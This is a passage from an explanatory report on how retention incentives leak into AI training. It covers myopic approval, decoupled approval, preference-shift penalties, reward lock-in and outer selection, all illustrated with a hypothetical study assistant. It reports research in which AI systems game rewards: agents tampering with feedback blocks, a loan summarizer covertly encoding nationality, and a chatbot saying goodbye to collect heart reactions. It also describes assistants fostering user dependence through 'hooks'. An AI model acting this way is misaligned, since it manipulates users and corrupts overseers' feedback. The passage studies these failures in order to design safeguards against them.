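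However, the designer has to mark the right things as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues also tested the scheme on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it fine to build loyalty through good service. A study assistant built on that division would get full credit for hooks, because dependence would count as loyalty. Even if the designer marked dependence as delicate, the assistant would earn credit for a teaser that brings students back through curiosity, unless curiosity were marked too.

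In the simulation, harm also didn't require an incentive. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even under a recommender that chose at random. All three defaults slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Their accuracy was similar, and they added less than 15 percent to training time. The scheme is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable," meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Students' independence may not be stable, because bare answers can erode it even if the assistant gives them only because people like them.

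The score is hard to estimate outside a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects span several steps, experiments alone generally can't identify it. A company can observe students who got a hook and students who got a lesson, but it can't observe a student who got the hook on Monday and whose dependence then developed as if they had got the lesson. It would have to make further assumptions about how students change.

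### Asking about a reply that wasn't sent

Decoupled approval deals with influence over whoever gives the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks users how satisfied they are. The assistant could learn to make its users easier to satisfy.

Like MONA, their method combines myopic training with far-sighted approval. In each situation, the policy draws two actions independently. It carries out one, and the overseer judges the other, called the query. Training then updates the policy as follows:

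$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\delta(s,k) + c\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is the size of the update. $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest approval of query $k$ in situation $s$, and $c$ is any distortion caused by the action the system actually took. The last factor is the direction that makes the query more likely. These directions average to zero across the possible queries, and the distortion doesn't depend on which query the policy drew, so the distortion cancels on average.

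Suppose the flattering hook's rating of 0.85 consists of 0.70 for its content and 0.15 from the good mood it puts the student in. Under ordinary ratings, it beats the lesson's 0.80. Now suppose the assistant sends each reply half the time and, independently of which one it sent, asks the student to rate one of the two drafts. The student's mood depends on which reply was sent, not on which draft is rated, so it adds 0.075 on average to both ratings. The lesson gets 0.875 and the hook 0.775.

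This works only if flattery in one reply raises the ratings of both drafts equally. If the student feels flattered only while reading the draft they are rating, the hook again gets the full extra 0.15. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and exclude them from their guarantee. Much of the appeal of flattering or agreeable replies probably falls into this category, because the text that sways the rater is the text being rated. Decoupling should work better against influence that builds up beforehand, as when a user has grown fond of a companion persona and rates everything generously.

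Uesato and colleagues tested the method on agents that collected apples in a simulated 3D world. Pairs of movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could raise its score by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
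| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |

An agent trained on feedback it couldn't alter also disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, so decoupling with policy gradients reduced disturbances to the level of accidental contact. However, most of the improvement came from myopic approval. Agents trained on approval of their own actions didn't seek out the blocks, but they moved any they came across while gathering apples. The penalty failed because the agent learned to shift the blocks in small steps that the detector missed.

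The approval signal came from a network trained on the true reward, so it was far more accurate than a person's would be. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval may be harder to give for actions that never happen. A teacher judging an unsent hint, for example, has to imagine the student's answer instead of reading it to see whether the hint helped.

### Penalizing shifts in preferences

The fourth scheme leaves long-run engagement in the reward but penalizes the system for changing users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) start with logs of what users saw and what they chose. They assume a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, then train a model to infer each user's preferences and predict how they will change. The model can simulate the effect of a new recommender before anyone uses it.

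To decide which changes are suspect, they compare them with two "safe" alternatives. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would happen under a recommender that picks at random, which they call natural. The system earns

$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{natural}})$$

where each term is the engagement value of the chosen item, judged by the user's current, initial or natural preferences, and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count. An item that appeals only to the person the recommender has created scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

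The experiment used simulated people whose behavior was more predictable with some tastes than with others, so a recommender could gain by changing their tastes. The totals below are for equal weights and access to the true simulated users.

| Preferences used to judge engagement | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
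| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalized systems trained on the sum, so their higher sums are expected. Looking further ahead made the system worse by the initial and natural standards without the penalty but better with it, because planning ahead also helped the penalized system avoid shifts that would reduce later reward. This supports repairing the long-run reward instead of discarding it.

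The tradeoff was a fall in ordinary engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement might consider it large.

They also trained systems entirely inside the learned model. On the true simulated users, the penalized system scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but overestimated the unpenalized system's score at 7.17, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the damage.

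A penalty has to outweigh what the system gains from making users dependent. Suppose the study assistant receives a fixed penalty whenever a reply makes a student dependent. With no limit on sessions, the penalty must exceed 5, more than six times the highest rating a lesson can get, before teaching scores higher than the plain hook. If dependent students returned with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed 12. A path-specific objective avoids this problem by removing that gain.

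### Reward lock-in

A system can be scored by the user's initial preferences, which it can't have corrupted yet. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that this can still go badly wrong, because the system then favors whatever the user wanted at the start, even if they later have good reason to change their mind. They call this reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when scoring begins, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one, and converts him back if he recovers.

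The same could happen to a student who arrives already dependent, perhaps because of another app. In an extended version of the two-state example, the assistant can teach dependent students too. These students rate a lesson at 0.5 and a bare answer at 0.7. Each lesson has a 0.2 chance of making them independent, after which they rate lessons at 0.8. Every student attends a fixed number of sessions, which excludes the effect of return visits.

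If students score each session by their preferences at the time, always teaching earns more total reward than always answering once there are at least 15 sessions. The early lessons earn less than answers would, but the student's later appreciation makes up the difference. If every session is scored by the dependent student's initial preferences, a lesson always earns 0.5 and an answer 0.7. Teaching then never earns more than answering, because a recovery that the student would welcome adds nothing to the reward.

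Measuring the preferences again next term wouldn't necessarily help. A student who has received only bare answers may still prefer them, and the new measurement would treat that preference as genuine. Freezing a path-specific objective at the student's current state has a similar weakness. In the ice cream example, if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Likewise, an assistant with this objective would have no incentive to make a student dependent, but it would also have no incentive to help a student who already is.

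Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can even lead a system to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that optimizes for his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores each step at −10 once he is a poet.

Using natural change as the standard allows for some growth, since a student's tastes can mature without the assistant. But it gives no credit for helping the student develop further than they would have alone, which is the purpose of a tutor. Under a stricter version, which forbids any departure from natural change, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples.

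They also propose accepting influence only when every possible version of the user would prefer the system's behavior to inaction. They worry that this may rule out too much. For the study assistant, it might rule out too little, because both dependent and independent students may prefer an assistant that only gives answers over having none.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that designers should govern it rather than aim for neutrality. This approach suits a tutor, which ought to change its students. It also requires someone to decide which changes are welcome, which a formula based on initial or natural preferences can't do.

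### What a company would need to know

The schemes differ mainly in what they demand from the company that trains the assistant.

| Scheme | What the company must supply | How a hook could still earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original-opinion reward | A model of how uninfluenced students rate replies and whether they return | New students already like it |
| Path-specific objective | A causal diagram, a measure of dependence and a default for how it develops | It works by a route that nobody marked |
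| Decoupled approval | An overseer who can judge replies that the student never received | It sways whoever is judging it |
| Preference-shift penalty | A model of how students change, a standard for acceptable change and a weight | It gains more than the penalty costs |

Decoupled approval needs no model of the student and no baseline, so it is probably the easiest to try, but it depends most on the overseer's foresight. The other three can work with less foresight, but they need data on how students change. To collect that data, a company has to follow students over time and sometimes test them without the assistant. Those records would also show how often each student came back, and the company would have to keep that from becoming a training target.

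No published trial appears to have tested any of the four schemes on real users. Everitt and colleagues analyzed theirs only theoretically, and the other three have simulation results. Chai's chatbot came closest in form to an original-opinion reward, because it selected replies using a fixed model of earlier users' reactions. But those users had already spent time with Chai's chatbots, and the company's aim was to keep people talking.

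## How retention gets back in through the approval signal

A company can train its study assistant on one reply at a time and still reward hooks that bring students back. Suppose it scores each reply by the student's current rating plus a forecast of their later ratings from a model fitted to past usage. Training then passes no reward back from later sessions, but it favors the same replies as training with a long horizon.

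### When the label contains the future

In symbols, the label for reply $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$L(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is tonight's rating, $s'$ is the situation at the student's next session, and $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the total of the ratings the current policy $\pi$ would earn from then on. If the student never returns, that total is zero.

Now let a new policy, $\pi'$, give the reply with the highest label in every situation. If $\pi'$ handles one session and $\pi$ handles the rest, the expected total is at least as high as if $\pi$ had handled them all, because that total is exactly what the label measures. The same holds for the next session and every one after it:

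$$V^{\pi}(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}[r_0 + V^{\pi}(s_1)] \le \mathbb{E}[r_0 + r_1 + V^{\pi}(s_2)] \le \dots \le V^{\pi'}(s_0)$$

The averages are over replies written by $\pi'$, so a learner that only seeks the best label on each single reply still gets a long-run total at least as high as before. This is the policy improvement theorem. Alternating between refitting the forecast and choosing the replies with the best labels is policy iteration, a standard method of long-horizon reinforcement learning.

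In the two-state student example, suppose the assistant starts by always teaching. A forecast fitted to its logs assigns a value of 1.6 to an independent student and 7 to a dependent one, which, as before, gives the lesson a label of 1.60 and the plain hook 2.60. The one-step learner picks the hook, so after a single round the assistant always leaves hooks, which is the best policy when the number of sessions is unlimited. If the company then refits the forecast to the new assistant's logs, the labels become 2.43 for the lesson and 3.27 for the hook, and nothing more changes.

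The forecast can have this effect even when it is far off, because the hook wins as long as the model's estimate of a dependent student's value is above about 1.44, roughly a fifth of the true figure.

Even a forecast that covers only the next session can end up favoring the hook. Suppose each round's label is the rating plus a prediction of the label the next session would get under the previous round's definition. The horizon then grows by one session per round, so in the third round the hook scores higher than the lesson, as it did when the label counted three sessions.

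Farquhar and colleagues prove the same result about MONA. If the approval equals the future reward an expert could expect, the trained policy earns at least as much as the expert. If it equals the future reward of the best possible policy, the trained policy is also the best possible. They offer this as evidence that myopic training need not produce a weak system. But the best policy is the one that earns the most reward, and when the reward is a student's ratings over all sessions, that policy leaves hooks to bring the student back.

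Their theorem about control incentives still holds here, since this student's real next session never affects tonight's reward. The incentive comes from a number the company calculated beforehand from other students' sessions.

### A chatbot trained this way

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta et al., 2025) turns the equivalence into a training method for chatbots. A company releases the current chatbot in an A/B test and logs whole conversations with their outcomes, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint. It fits a model that predicts from each reply how well the conversation will end. Then it trains the chatbot on single replies, using those predictions as the reward, and releases the result for another round. The paper proves that each round improves the policy for the whole conversation, provided the predictions are accurate and the training finds better-scoring replies.

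They tested the method on six negotiation games between two small language models. They also trained a myopic version with the same optimizer but a discount factor of zero, so that it treated every turn as a separate problem. On new negotiations, the myopic version scored 0.58 at dividing a set of objects and 0.55 at settling a project with five disputed issues. Putting predicted outcomes in the label raised these scores to 0.70 and 0.65. The advantage was smaller in three other games, and in the sixth the two versions were about even.

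In some of the games, the chatbot learned to reveal its own priorities less often and to concede minor points in exchange for major ones. Nobody had rewarded these tactics directly, but they helped several turns later, and the label for the single reply reflected that later benefit.

The negotiating partners were simulated, and no game lasted beyond one conversation. But the method works with any outcome a company can log, so a company could presumably use "came back within a week" instead of a purchase.

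An assistant that has never left a hook has some protection, because a model fitted to its logs has no examples of what follows one. To fix such gaps, Jiang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the chatbot's tone, length and use of emoji during data collection. That could easily produce a few hooks. If 5 percent of the logged replies to independent students were hooks, the labels would be 1.65 for the lesson and 2.64 for the hook.

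### Six ways to construct approval

How much the label reflects future outcomes depends on how the overseer decides on approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to do this, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each to the study assistant.

| How the overseer gets the approval | Rule for judging a reply |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | Approve it if it would help you teach this student to subtract fractions |
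| Forecasts its value if the system continues, without seeing what the system does | Approve it if it looks useful for a student whom the assistant will go on tutoring |
| Delegates the forecast to a stronger predictor | Give it the score that a research team or prediction market expects |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | Take over the tutoring and approve the reply by how your sessions turn out |
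| Has the system finish the task in a simulator | Let the assistant tutor a simulated student for a month and add up the ratings |
| Lets the system finish the task for real | Wait a month and add up this student's real ratings |

The last rule is equivalent to ordinary long-horizon training, and Farquhar and colleagues say it has no benefit. They expect that, in general, the more approval depends on outcomes, the more reward a system will collect and the less safe it will be.

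Delegation can hide the reason for a high forecast from the overseer, even when the overseer asks only for a forecast. In the loan experiment, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality, bet on a high reward and keep the reason to themselves. The same could happen in a market on a student's future ratings. Traders who knew that bare answers bring students back would bid those replies up, and the overseer would see only a high price.

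A simulator limits the system to tricks that work in the simulation. A month of simulated ratings favors the lesson if simulated students can't become dependent, but the hook if they can. Real students can become dependent, so a more realistic simulator could make the assistant worse.

The ranking also omits an important factor, the outcome the overseer has in mind. If a teacher takes over the tutoring and then scores students on an unaided worksheet, the signal uses real outcomes, but the hook would do badly. A forecast of next week's satisfaction can favor the hook, even though it ranks at the safe end of the list.

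### Approval from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the riskier constructions in their loan experiment, in which a model decides on applications using its own summaries of them. They built the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Judging by finances alone would give the right answer only 70 percent of the time.

For this test, they passed each summary to a frozen model, which training never changed, and let it make the loan decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The model in training therefore had no incentive to cooperate with its later self.

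It hacked the reward anyway, by writing more negative summaries for English applicants, which led the frozen model to reject them. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications and found that the decisions depended on it. When a language model judged the summaries without seeing any loan decision, the hacking did not appear.

An example from ordinary training shows how little is needed for the code to work. Two applicants, identical except that one was Welsh and the other English, each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The Welsh woman's summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English woman's warned that it left very little disposable income.

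In ordinary training, too, the model first learned a hack that worked on a frozen reader, and only later developed a version that depended more on reading its own summaries. The easiest hack required only a reader that responded predictably, not one that was part of the scheme.

A student can be that predictable reader. The hook works on the student no matter who writes tomorrow's reply, so replacing the assistant's future self with a trustworthy tutor doesn't remove the reward for using it.

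### Approval from a trained model

In practice, nobody can pay teachers to judge millions of replies, so a company would train a model to do it. Heath tried this in the box-pushing grid, where an agent can block a camera to collect extra reward. The comparison figures come from data MONA's developers had released, not from new training runs.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
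|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's approver had two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move was part of intended behavior, and the other the probability that it was part of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best version was trained on 512 examples.

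The zero in the bottom row is weak evidence of safety. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, and no run in the study went beyond 3,072, compared with about a million for the original agents. Most settings had only one run, and every run used a toy environment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the approver may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, good or bad. Longer training could produce a competent, honest agent or bring the hacking back.

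The approver also had training examples labeled for which behavior was hacking, an advantage that a study assistant's overseer would lack. The equivalent would be a large set of replies labeled by whether they made students dependent, and a company with such a set would already have solved much of the problem.

### Fitting labels to retention

Return visits come late and are hard to attribute to any one reply, so companies that want retention look for something they can measure sooner.

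*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest combined 174 measures of what users did on a given day into about a thousand candidate measures. Pinterest then used a statistical model to predict from them which light users would soon become regular ones. The predictions were moderately accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

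Raw activity was a poor guide to frequency of use. Light browsing across many topics seemed to predict more frequent use, but it predicted less frequent use once the analysis controlled for how much each user had seen. Saving images and following a chain of related ones still predicted more frequent use. People also returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. The paper acknowledges that these are correlations.

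Pinterest turned the findings into labels. One rewards a recommendation for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, another penalizes images that people open and leave almost at once, and a third rewards interest in a new kind of content. The ranking model learns to predict some of these alongside immediate clicks and saves. The paper calls such signals a "practical surrogate for the long-horizon rewards" and presents them as a way to avoid some difficulties of reinforcement learning.

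In live tests on the home feed, the label for deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36 percent and weekly active users by 0.1 percent. Pinterest now uses such labels in its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

Pinterest also used retention to set the details. It at first penalized any image that a user abandoned within a second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but retention fell among less frequent users, so engineers cut the threshold for those users to half a second. This is not evidence that Pinterest made people dependent, and penalizing unwanted images is probably good for users. But if some content did bring people back by making them dependent, this procedure would find early signs of dependence and reward those signs.

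Meta has done something similar with a chatbot, though with a much weaker link to retention. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta AI partly on "love reactions," the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up.

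Users attach hearts to about one message in a thousand, so Han and colleagues trained a model to predict them and added its score to the chatbot's reward. With a low weight on that score, hearts rose by 9.7 percent in live tests, and the average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in offline evaluations. With a high weight, hearts rose by 28 percent and helpfulness fell by 16 percent. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

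The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent under the high weight, and some of these came when the user didn't want to leave. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suspect this hack may work against long-term engagement, but they don't report what happened to retention.

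So choosing a label for its link to retention doesn't guarantee more retention. Hard optimization can break a loose correlation, and in this case it may have driven people away. Retention probably influences the signal more at Pinterest, which screened about a thousand candidates against later use, than in the work of Han and colleagues, who compared three kinds of reaction. The more candidates a company screens, the closer the one it chooses can come to measuring retention itself.

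Chai's labels were somewhere in between, and the company could choose how many later messages they depended on. Irvine and colleagues counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. Conversations grew longer when they raised that number from one to two, but raising it further didn't help. Labels that depend on more later messages are also noisier, which limits how far ahead a company can usefully extend them.

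### Leaks without a forecast

Retention can also reach the approval when no model predicts it and no label mentions it.

Retention can get back in through the instructions given to raters. Nie and colleagues, who openly wanted engagement, revised their annotators' questions over time, partly in response to feedback from live use. A company that wanted to avoid rewarding retention could still end up doing so if someone noticed that friendly sign-offs bring students back and added "prefer a warm ending" to the guidelines, even though the raters would never see a usage figure. In the two-state example, the plain hook beats the lesson if such a rule adds just over 0.1 to its approval, or just over 0.3 if the overseer also gives the lesson its approval of 0.2.

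The weights in a combined reward can carry the same information. Pinterest ranks images by a weighted sum of several predictions and adjusts the weights to improve retention while holding immediate engagement steady. Suppose the study assistant's reward is the rating plus a weighted warmth score, and the hook is 0.4 warmer than the lesson. Any warmth weight above 0.25 favors the hook. A company that tried ten weights and kept the one with the most return visits would probably choose one above 0.25, even though neither part of the reward measures anything after tonight.

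AI judges are open to this kind of tuning because they are easy to change. A developer might write twenty prompts for judging whether a reply helps the student, then keep the one whose scores best match usage. Even if every prompt were about learning, this selection would favor whichever interpretation of "helps" is most associated with students coming back.

The assistant can also change the people who approve its replies. Suppose the company asks a random sample of its current users to judge new replies. If the assistant always leaves hooks, 30 percent of students eventually become dependent, but they return so often that they account for 64 percent of all sessions. A sample drawn from sessions would consist mostly of dependent students.

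Suppose that dependent students rate a lesson at 0.5 and a bare answer at 0.7, as in the earlier example of reward lock-in, while independent students rate them at 0.8 and 0.7. The lesson would average 0.61 in the sample and the bare answer 0.70. The bare answer scores higher whenever dependent students make up more than a third of the judges. This happens even though nobody rewards or predicts a return visit, because the assistant has changed how some students rate its responses, and those students supply most of the ratings the company receives.

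Paid raters and teachers are less exposed, but they can still be affected. A teacher who has used the assistant for a year may have come to treat its style as the standard for good help. A judge model may also favor that style if its training data includes many of the assistant's own replies.

### Checks for a leak

A company or an outside auditor can start by tracing what went into the approver: the data behind any model, the instructions to raters, the prompts for AI judges, the weights, and the record of why the company rejected the alternatives. Checking dates would catch some retention signals. Pinterest's system, for example, pairs each recommendation with what the same user did later that day, and an auditor would spot such a label at once. But a date check would miss the heart emoji, because users attach it to a single reply. Han and colleagues chose it for its link to retention in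 the second week, so the trace has to cover decisions as well as data.

If retention data went into a model, the company can measure its effect by refitting the model as if every student were equally likely to return. In the two-state example, the hook's label was 2.60 and the lesson's was 1.60. With everyone's return rate set to 0.5, the labels become 1.48 and 1.60, so the lesson ranks higher. A change in the ranking shows that it depended on differences in return rates. If the approver had no link to retention, the refit would not change its ranking. The test doesn't detect anything that entered through a person's decision, such as adopting a guideline about warm endings, unless the company can also undo that decision.

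An auditor can also use the swap test from the loan experiment here, by adding an offer to do the next problem or a remark about missing the student to a complete explanation and checking whether approval rises. This works for hooks that the auditor can add or remove without changing the rest of the reply. It is harder to use on a bare answer, where the hook is the missing explanation.

To check whether the assistant has shaped the judgment of the users who rate it, the company can ask people who have never used it to rate the same replies. Replies that the two groups rate differently are worth investigating, though a difference isn't proof, since experience can also teach people what is useful.

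The most informative test would compare the approver's rankings with those of independent teachers. Where the approver ranks a reply much higher than the teachers do, it may have picked up something about learning that they missed, or only what brings students back. If students who got those replies do better on worksheets they complete without help, the approver was right, but if they only return more often, the approval signal is rewarding retention. The return records needed for this comparison should be kept by someone outside the team that trains the approver.

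## How choosing between model versions restores the long horizon

Even if a company keeps retention entirely out of the approval signal, it can still select for retention when it chooses which version of the study assistant to release. Choosing between trained versions of a system by a metric is called outer selection.

Suppose the company permanently assigns each student in the two-state example to either a version that always teaches or one that always uses the plain hook. It would ship the teaching version if it compared average ratings (0.80 versus 0.70), but the hook version if it compared sessions per student (4.67 versus 2).

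Myopic training on those ratings would tend to remove hooks, but choosing between model versions can add them. Versions differ in many small ways unrelated to retention, such as the mix of training examples or the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Suppose one version happens to use hooks in 5 percent of its replies to independent students and another in 10 percent. The first gets 2.16 sessions per student. The second gets 2.31, about 7 percent more, and its average rating is only slightly lower, at 0.78 instead of 0.79. If the company ships the second version and builds the next ones from it, hooks can become more common with each release, unless training removes them faster than selection adds them.

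Meta's AI characters are a documented case of this arrangement. Nie and colleagues gave the model fixed pieces of conversation and used reinforcement learning to improve only the next reply. They then tested each new version on randomly assigned users, typically with 10 percent of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over a week. One of their two main measures, engagement breadth, is the average share of the test period in which a user was active, so a version could score higher by bringing people back. Meta also used A/B tests to choose its training methods, switching reinforcement learning algorithms partway through because the new one produced better engagement.

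When the training signal and the week-long test disagreed, Meta followed the test. On prompts from real users, a reward model scored the twelfth version's reply higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the 50 to 65 percent typical of successful versions. But in the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely moved. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and they set a ceiling of 65 percent for later versions. The correction was sensible, but it means Meta used a week of user behavior to decide how far to trust its ratings of single replies.

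### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this kind of selection can make a myopic learner act for the future. They begin with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call the change a system causes in its users "auto-induced distributional shift."

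In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behavior would improve performance. It is *hidden* from a learner that behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and *revealed* to one that would learn to exploit it, given enough capacity and training. Training on single sessions hides the incentive to leave a plain hook but doesn't remove it, because students who get hooks still come back more often. Changing the training procedure could therefore reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

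The change that Krueger and colleagues tried was population-based training, a method for tuning a learner's settings while it trains:

1. Many learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The procedure compares their performance.
3. It replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent.
4. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, and training resumes.

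Many tuning methods adjust only the settings, but this one also copies what a learner has learned. A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a model and builds the next ones from the version that performs best.

### Two tests for myopic learners

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In each, a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes if it ignores that opportunity.

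In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss on the current step. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. This raises the expected loss on the current step by at least 0.25 but lowers the loss later.

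The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step and costs 1 on the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should defect. (The usual moral labels mislead here, because cooperating is the failure. It corresponds to the plain hook, which gives up 0.1 in tonight's rating for the sake of later sessions.)

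With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests. When population-based training was added, they often failed, even though their own training was still fully myopic and the reward hadn't changed. Failures were most common with large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to favor future reward, and shorter intervals create more chances for that learner to be copied.

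Choosing between model versions restores the long horizon partly because the choice depends on performance over a longer period than the learners optimize for. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximized total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit, and selection credits its current policy with that benefit. If one learner in a group of cooperators switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5, while the others keep earning 0.

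The same correlation can mislead a learner even without outer selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. The learner tried a random action a tenth of the time and otherwise repeated whichever action looked best, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs it settled on cooperating most of the time, and the problem persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

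To produce this failure, the researchers gave the learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and always started it in a situation where it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it gives no reason to think that such failures are common.

An A/B test that assigns each student to one version makes the same comparison that misled the Q-learner. The company compares students who get repeated hooks with students who get repeated lessons. The test correctly measures which version brings more visits, so its result includes the hooks' effects across sessions, which single-session training was meant to leave out.

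### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners around so that they can't collect on their own investments. With three learners and three copies of the environment, it works like this:

1. Learner A acts in copy 1, B in copy 2 and C in copy 3, and each gets its reward.
2. Everyone moves along by one, so A goes to copy 2, B to copy 3 and C to copy 1.
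3. If A cooperated in copy 1, C arrives there and gets the benefit.
4. When the procedure compares the three, A's sacrifice has lowered its own score and raised a competitor's, so selection has no reason to favor A.

If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison. In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it eliminated the Q-learning failures in every run. It worked less well with ten learners and a comparison after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time.

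They then roughly simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the system picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article on a topic increases that type of user's interest in the topic. Users who are more interested in what they see also become more loyal, and loyal types arrive more often. The recommender learns only to predict the next click. Population-based training compared the accuracy of 20 recommenders every ten steps.

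Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. One type of user typically made up the whole audience within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues built these effects on users into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection strengthened them, and only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. At lower accuracy, selection was associated with less change in users than ordinary training was, so tests on a weak system might miss the problem.

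Context swapping failed here, mainly making learning harder for recommenders trained without selection. With selection, it had no significant effect on how much the users changed. Krueger and colleagues believe that the method doesn't suit this environment because its copies diverge. The best recommendations for one audience may then be wrong for another, so swapping keeps moving a recommender to users it hasn't adapted to. They didn't test this explanation separately.

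For the study assistant, swapping would mean giving each student a different version every night. A hook left by Monday's version would send the student to whichever version is assigned on Tuesday. Students also come to differ as versions teach them different methods or save different notes about them, so the company might face a milder form of the recommender's problem. Swapping removes only the advantage that one version has over another, so if every version leaves hooks at the same rate, none is at a disadvantage for doing so.

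### How much a release decision can select

An A/B test that decides whether to release an update resembles a step of evolution. The company makes a change, keeps it if the metric rises, and drops it otherwise. One could also describe this as reinforcement learning in which a whole update gets a reward of 1 or 0. If the metric is retention, the company keeps the updates that raise retention, whatever their designers intended. Companies have reasons to use that metric, since return visits are easier to measure than whether someone got the help they needed, and are more closely tied to revenue.

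However, each test supplies little information. A decision to ship or not carries at most one bit, and choosing the best of ten versions carries about 3.3 bits, whereas training on individual replies can draw on many thousands of separate ratings. Release decisions alone therefore probably did not build an elaborate strategy for keeping users. But once training has produced a version with more hooks and a version with fewer, one bit is enough to choose between them.

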